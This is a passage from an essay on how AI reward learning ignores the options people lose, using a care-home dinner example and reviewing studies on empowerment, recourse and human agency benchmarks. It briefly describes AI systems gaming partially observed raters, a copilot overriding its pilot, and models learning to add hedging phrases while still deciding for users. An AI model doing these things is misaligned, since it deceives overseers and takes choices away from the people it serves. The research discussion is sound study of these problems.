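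In the very bad cases, the person picked what looked like the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues note that this can't happen if the list includes everything the person could choose and she has more than one option, but the poor woman has only one. They suggest that designers lean towards assuming a larger choice set, which is reasonable for most of their cases but would make matters worse for her.

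A robot's errors about which options a person had can provably cancel out on average. This requires that the robot be as likely to mistake one choice set for another as the reverse, and that the person would choose the same thing from both. Neither condition is likely to hold when people have lost options. Records seldom mention what was unavailable, so the robot will probably assume too many options more often than too few. And if the person would have taken a missing option, they would not choose the same thing from both sets.

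The care home could easily create this error itself. After it has served only one dish each evening for a year, its records might show that a resident ate stew on 200 evenings. A new system that learns from those records and assumes she could have had fish will infer that she is very fond of stew.

### Waiting for the consequences

A natural reply is that developers should score results over a longer period. A resident who keeps getting the wrong dinner may lose weight, complain or move out, and a reward covering the whole year would count these outcomes against serving a single dish.

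Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, found that judging a reply by the conversation that follows can improve training. When a request is ambiguous, a language model can guess what the user means or ask. They suspect that models often guess because raters usually judge one reply at a time, and a complete answer looks better than a question. So they simulated how the conversation would continue and preferred whichever reply led to the answer the user wanted. On a test of factual questions, three small models trained this way to ask clarifying questions scored 4 to 6 points higher out of 100 than the same models trained with a standard reward model.

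This works because a wrong guess eventually shows up in the results, so it helps much less when the guess is right. Zhang and colleagues broke ties in favour of answering directly so that models wouldn't ask unnecessary questions. That is sensible for factual questions, but it also means that when asking and guessing satisfy the same number of users, the small drawback of asking is enough to make guessing the preferred response.

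Long-run results therefore mainly reflect binding losses, where somebody would have taken the missing option. If a resident would always have picked stew and doesn't care whether anyone asks her, removing the fish has no effect on any later result. If she does care, she may enjoy the stew less, as Intropi's argument about endorsement suggests. A score that included her enjoyment would then reflect the loss, at least until she got used to it.

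### Knowing the difference

Language models can explain the difference between fasting and starving, and most could summarise Sen's argument, but this doesn't change the reward. If the reward for dinner is r(b), training still favours the single dish, even if the model notices that people have lost options. Understanding people better may make the problem worse, because it improves the model's predictions, and with good predictions the model can earn the reward without offering a choice.

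The objection is stronger against real systems, which seldom learn from a single reward. Developers may also train a model on examples of considerate behaviour or on written principles about respecting people's decisions. Such training can lead the model to offer a choice that its reward for dinner doesn't require. But that model isn't trained only on outcomes, because some of its training concerns options.

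Some evidence suggests that models don't automatically support people's choices as they become more capable. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour, using 500 simulated requests for each. The models averaged 24.2% on asking clarifying questions. Twelve of the older models scored below 10%, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%.

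Other behaviours didn't show the same apparently steady progress. In one set of tests, a user asked the model to make an important life decision for them and said they would act on the answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% for leaving the decision to the user, and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping appropriate boundaries with users who wanted a close relationship, and the later Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

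All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate. Sturgeon and colleagues also didn't test whether the models understood the value of choice, so the results can't show that a model understood this value but failed to act on it. The results suggest that developers can't count on general improvements in ability to solve the problem.

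### What human raters see

Human raters may object to a missing option even if nobody has told them to look for one. A rater who watched staff serve fish without asking might well give the dinner a lower score. Her score would then depend on the choice set as well as the outcome, and the indifference argument would no longer apply.

She can do this only if she sees what happened before the plate arrived. If her screen shows only a resident eating fish, she has the same information as the observer in the village. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that raters who see only part of what happened can reward a system for making things look better than they are. In the care home nobody needs to hide anything, because a photograph of a contented resident with her favourite dinner doesn't show whether she had a choice.

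Even raters who could see the missing dishes may not notice them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater who compares two results with limited attention. Leaving aside habits such as favouring whichever result comes first, the probability that she picks the better one is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × Δ)),

where Δ is how much better it is, on full reflection, and β is now how much attention she pays to the difference.

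Suppose a dinner with a choice is better by 2. A fully attentive rater, with β at 1, prefers it 88% of the time, while a rater who is a tenth as attentive prefers it only 55% of the time. A fully attentive rater would also prefer it 55% of the time if it were better by only 0.2, so the ratings alone can't show whether raters think the choice is unimportant or have barely noticed it. Xing calls these cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and proves that even unlimited ratings of this kind can't generally distinguish them.

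Extra ratings help establish which dinner is better if raters give the choice even a little attention, but not if they ignore it entirely. The number of ratings needed grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many.

Directing people's attention may work better than collecting more ratings. People who teach a robot attend to some features of a task and neglect others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks about the neglected features and explains what to look for. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and the two worked best together. For the care home, this would mean showing raters the menu as well as the meal and asking whether the resident could have had something else.

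## Giving AI systems information about options

The economists who studied dialysis clinics and car insurance had to infer which options people had, because nobody had written them down. But an AI system that runs dinner in a care home draws up the menu itself, so its developers can store "fish, chosen from fish, stew and curry" as easily as "ate fish" and use the longer record when they score the system. If the score ignores lost alternatives, that is because of what the developers chose to log and reward.

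Logging the menu prevents a later system from inferring that a resident loves stew when stew was her only option. It also lets the home experiment by having the system offer all three dishes again on a few randomly chosen evenings, which would be an access shifter the home controls. If one resident in twenty chose a dish other than the one the system would have served her, the missing dishes would be a binding constraint for about 5% of residents on a typical evening. The other 95% also lose the choice, but the home can't tell from their orders whether they mind.

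The log covers only what the system offers. It doesn't show whether a resident can walk to the café next door or has a bad hip that prevents it. It may also list dishes that weren't options for her, because the kitchen had run out or she didn't turn the menu over. The home could learn some of this by asking residents, as in a survey.

### Testing what a person could reach

A log also leaves out what the system would have offered if the person had behaved differently. Someone whose film service shows her only thrillers might want to know whether she could get it to suggest a documentary. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) shows how to find out. A user can reach a film if some change she is allowed to make to her ratings would lead the system to recommend it. Her "recourse" is the share of films she hasn't seen that she can reach. The "availability" of films is the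 share that at least one user can reach.

The systems they study represent each film as a list of numbers and each user as another list of the same length. To predict a user's rating of a film, a system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then recommends the films with the highest predicted ratings.

Suppose a comedy has the numbers (4, 0), a western has (0, 4) and a comic western has (2, 2). For a user with the numbers (1, 0.5), the predicted ratings are 4, 2 and 3, so she gets the comedy. But no user can get the comic western as her single top recommendation. Its numbers are the average of the other two films' numbers, so its predicted rating is always the average of theirs and can't be higher than both. Even someone who would love comic westerns above everything else couldn't bring one to the top, however she rated films. Dean and colleagues prove that,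 in general, if the system recommends one film at a time, the available films are those whose numbers are not a weighted average of other films' numbers.

Finding an exact answer for longer lists of recommendations takes too much computation, so they use a quicker test. For each film, they imagine a user with the same numbers as the film and check whether the film appears on her list. A film that appears is available, but one that doesn't might still be reachable by some other user, so the test gives only a lower bound on availability.

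They applied the test to models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 numbers per film, only about 60% of films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% passed. The films that failed were generally less popular, although some popular films failed and some unpopular ones passed. A film the system never recommends will probably collect few new ratings, which could keep it out of reach when developers retrain the model.

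Users need control over more ratings to reach films in a more complex model, so complex models aren't better for everyone. People who had rated few films could reach more films in the simpler models, while people with long rating histories could reach more in the complex ones. When users could react to only five new films, they had slightly more recourse if the system picked them at random than if it picked the ones it predicted they would like best.

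An auditor can run a recommender on a person's real ratings and then run it again on ratings the person never gave, without anyone having to change their ratings. This avoids Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, which the observer in the village faced because there was no way to rerun the villagers' day.

However, the audit applies only inside the system. A film can also be reachable even if the user doesn't know how to reach it. To get the documentary, she might have to give two stars to a particular musical, with no way of knowing that this would work. She is like the hungry woman who hasn't heard of the charity round the corner. Dean and colleagues also measure the difficulty of recourse by how far the new ratings would have to differ from the user's existing or predicted ones. This helps, but a small change can be as hard to guess as a large one.

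### Rewarding control

Developers can also make a person's options part of the reward. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed training assistants to increase a person's "empowerment", roughly how much her actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations she could bring about.

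They illustrate it with a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that maximises her empowerment opens both B and C without guessing which she wants. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

The reward in their method is

R = R<sub>original</sub> + c × E,

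where R<sub>original</sub> covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, E is the person's estimated empowerment and c is how much weight it gets. E depends on what she could do as well as on what she does, so the indifference argument no longer applies.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a simulated person trapped in the middle of a grid by four heavy blocks, which an assistant could move. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal always succeeded when it considered only two possible goals and one of them was right. When it considered every square a possible goal, it succeeded half the time. In the failures, it pushed a block onto the square the person wanted, and the person waited beside it. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person took about 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the goal-inferring assistant considered only two goals.

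Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an automatic copilot that couldn't detect the landing site. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one trained partly on empowerment. Calculating true empowerment would have been too slow, so they used a rough substitute, which was how widely the craft's final positions varied after random actions.

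With too much weight on empowerment, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover. A craft can go almost anywhere until it lands, so a copilot that aims only to keep options open has a reason to prevent the landing. People usually want options so that they can eventually take one. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more personal example. A couple who have a child can no longer go on holiday wherever they like, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them having children.

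Myers and colleagues also changed the definition of empowerment. Du and colleagues defined it as how much a person *could* affect the future if she used her actions as effectively as possible. "Effective empowerment" measures how much her actions do affect it, given how she actually behaves. This is much easier to estimate, because developers have records of what people do but not of everything they might have done.

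It removes the difference that matters between Sen's two people. If each person can either try to eat or not, and we use logarithms to base 2, being able to bring about two different results counts as 1 and having only one possible result counts as 0.

| Person | Tries to eat | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious man | Never | 1 | 0 |
| Poor woman | Every day | 0 | 0 |
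| Man with food who fasts every other day, at random | Half the time | 1 | 1 |

Under the original definition, the religious man has more empowerment than the poor woman because he would get food if he tried. Under the newer definition, effective empowerment, neither has any. The man always does the same thing, so his actions explain no variation in what happens to him. An assistant trained on effective empowerment would therefore get no reward for keeping his pantry full.

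This matters less in the settings Myers and colleagues had in mind, because people there do many different things. They tested their method in a cooking game with simulated human players. In a cramped kitchen, it earned an average score of 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. They also proved that, if people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and the assistant looks far enough ahead, greater effective empowerment guarantees people at least a certain average success. This theorem supports effective empowerment as a way to help people achieve their goals, but it doesn't address the value of unused options.

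*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest computer code. These assistants often write too much, and the programmer has to find and fix whatever they guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues therefore trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

They had a language model estimate how likely each continuation in existing programs was, then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 16, or about 6%, and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50% and 10%. The first three together have a probability of about 40%, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 4%, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

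In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained version limited to short suggestions. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. The tasks were all competition puzzles, so the results may not apply to ordinary programming.

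This method also assumes that people don't need to make a choice themselves if it can be predicted. That is a good assumption for programmers, few of whom want to type routine code. But Ellis and colleagues suggest that other assistants could also predict when someone would take an action and take it for her. The care-home resident who fasts every Friday lost his menu because his choice was predictable.

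It also matters whose options count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment by helping its user. This is a version of Basu's point that one person's options depend on what others do. For example, a robot that clears the boxes from one resident's corridor may have to leave them in her neighbour's.

### Which options matter

All these measures give weight to an option regardless of whether it is any good. A count of options can also be gamed, since a care home could raise its score by offering ten kinds of stew. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply the capability approach to AI in a way that avoids these problems. They start from Sen's formula for the capability set and add features of the society a person lives in, such as its roads and customs. They then set two conditions that an AI system must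 meet for its effect on a person to be morally permissible.

1. If she could live above a minimum level in every basic respect, such as health and bodily safety, she must still be able to.
2. For each of the best lives open to her by her own values, she must still have an option at least as good.

"Best" here means that no other available life is better in some respect and at least as good in all the others. Several of the lives available to a person can be best in this sense, because London and Heidari don't assume that she can rank everything on a single scale.

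Adding options that a person doesn't care about counts only as a "weak" benefit. One example is a smart speaker that plays music without her having to find her phone. A benefit is meaningful only if it improves her access to basic capabilities or to the kinds of life she values most, which a choice of ten kinds of stew would not do.

Applying the conditions requires information about a person's options. London and Heidari say that their criteria apply before a person chooses and are "not applicable ex-post". They also distinguish people who choose to live below a basic minimum, as in fasting, from people who have no alternative, as in starving. Taking away all the religious man's food violates the first condition even if he never meant to eat, because he can no longer be well nourished.

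Smaller losses are harder to classify. If the care home stops offering fish to a resident who likes stew better in every way, it breaks neither condition, because she still has the option she prefers. If fish is healthier but stew reminds her of home, neither is better in every respect, and taking away the fish breaks the second condition. The second condition therefore resembles elementary evaluation, except that it protects several best options instead of one. It would protect the act of choosing dinner only if her functionings included choosing, or if the care home described them in refined form.

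To apply these criteria, a care-home system would need information about many things, including the resident's health, her money, the local buses and what she thinks makes a good life. London and Heidari don't intend developers to automate the criteria and expect serious technical and ethical problems if anyone tries. They offer the model as a common vocabulary for people who design AI and people who study its ethics.

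### Whether assistants leave decisions to people

Evaluators can learn something about choice without a full list of options by examining how an assistant responds when a user tries to hand it a decision. HumanAgencyBench, the set of tests in which Sturgeon and colleagues found uneven support for users' choices, does this with simulated requests. In early trials, models nearly always left important decisions to the user, so the researchers made the requests harder to refuse by having the user argue that the model should decide, for example because she is too stressed.

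Another group of tests checks whether a model steers people away from unusual values. A simulated user might care deeply about palindromes and have to choose between a palindrome and more money. The model does well if it helps her act on what she cares about instead of pushing her towards the money. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst on this group.

Each response usually starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. Sturgeon and colleagues first tried multiple-choice questions, but the models' choices didn't match their free-form answers. Asking a model whether it would leave a decision to the user is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the chance to make the decision itself.

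These tests cover how a decision gets made, which Sen would call the process aspect of freedom, but not what the user can do afterwards. A model can get full marks for letting a tenant decide whether to move out, even if she can't afford to live anywhere else. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn against treating the results as a score to maximise, since some users would reasonably rather have a quick answer than a clarifying question.

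### What people approve of

Simulated requests can't show how often real people hand over their decisions, or whether they like the results. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

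A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each of these. For instance, an assistant might confirm a delusion, tell a user whether her partner is a bad person, or write every message she sends him. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its ratings on a test set were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written for them to send. They found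 signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may not return to say so.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when there were signs that they had come to believe something false.

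Developers who rewarded thumbs up would therefore tend to reward some conversations that could disempower people. Collecting ratings later would help with messages that users come to regret, but not with false beliefs that they continue to hold. Locke's man in the locked room would presumably also have rated his stay positively.

The data don't show that training on approval caused the behaviour, because people chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues tested the question more directly with a preference model. Such models predict which reply people would prefer, and developers use them as a reward in training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times and selected the replies the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the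 share of disempowering replies. This model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, didn't encourage disempowerment but did little to prevent it.

Developers could train a preference model to favour replies that support people's autonomy, as Sharma and colleagues recommend, but they would need a reliable way to recognise such replies. The language model that graded the replies in this experiment sometimes judged the same advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A system trained on those grades could learn to add the phrase while still making people's decisions for them.

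The study also can't show whether people had fewer options after using Claude. Sharma and colleagues write that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". By their definition, a prisoner who can't leave his cell isn't disempowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values. A woman who has an assistant write her comment on a plan to clear a forest is disempowered if the comment misstates her views, even though she could have written it herself.

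Testing whether assistants reduce what people can do would take a different kind of study. For example, researchers could take the assistant away from a random group of regular users for a week and see whether they can still write difficult messages themselves. Some might be able to but no longer want to, so the researchers would have to ask them to try.
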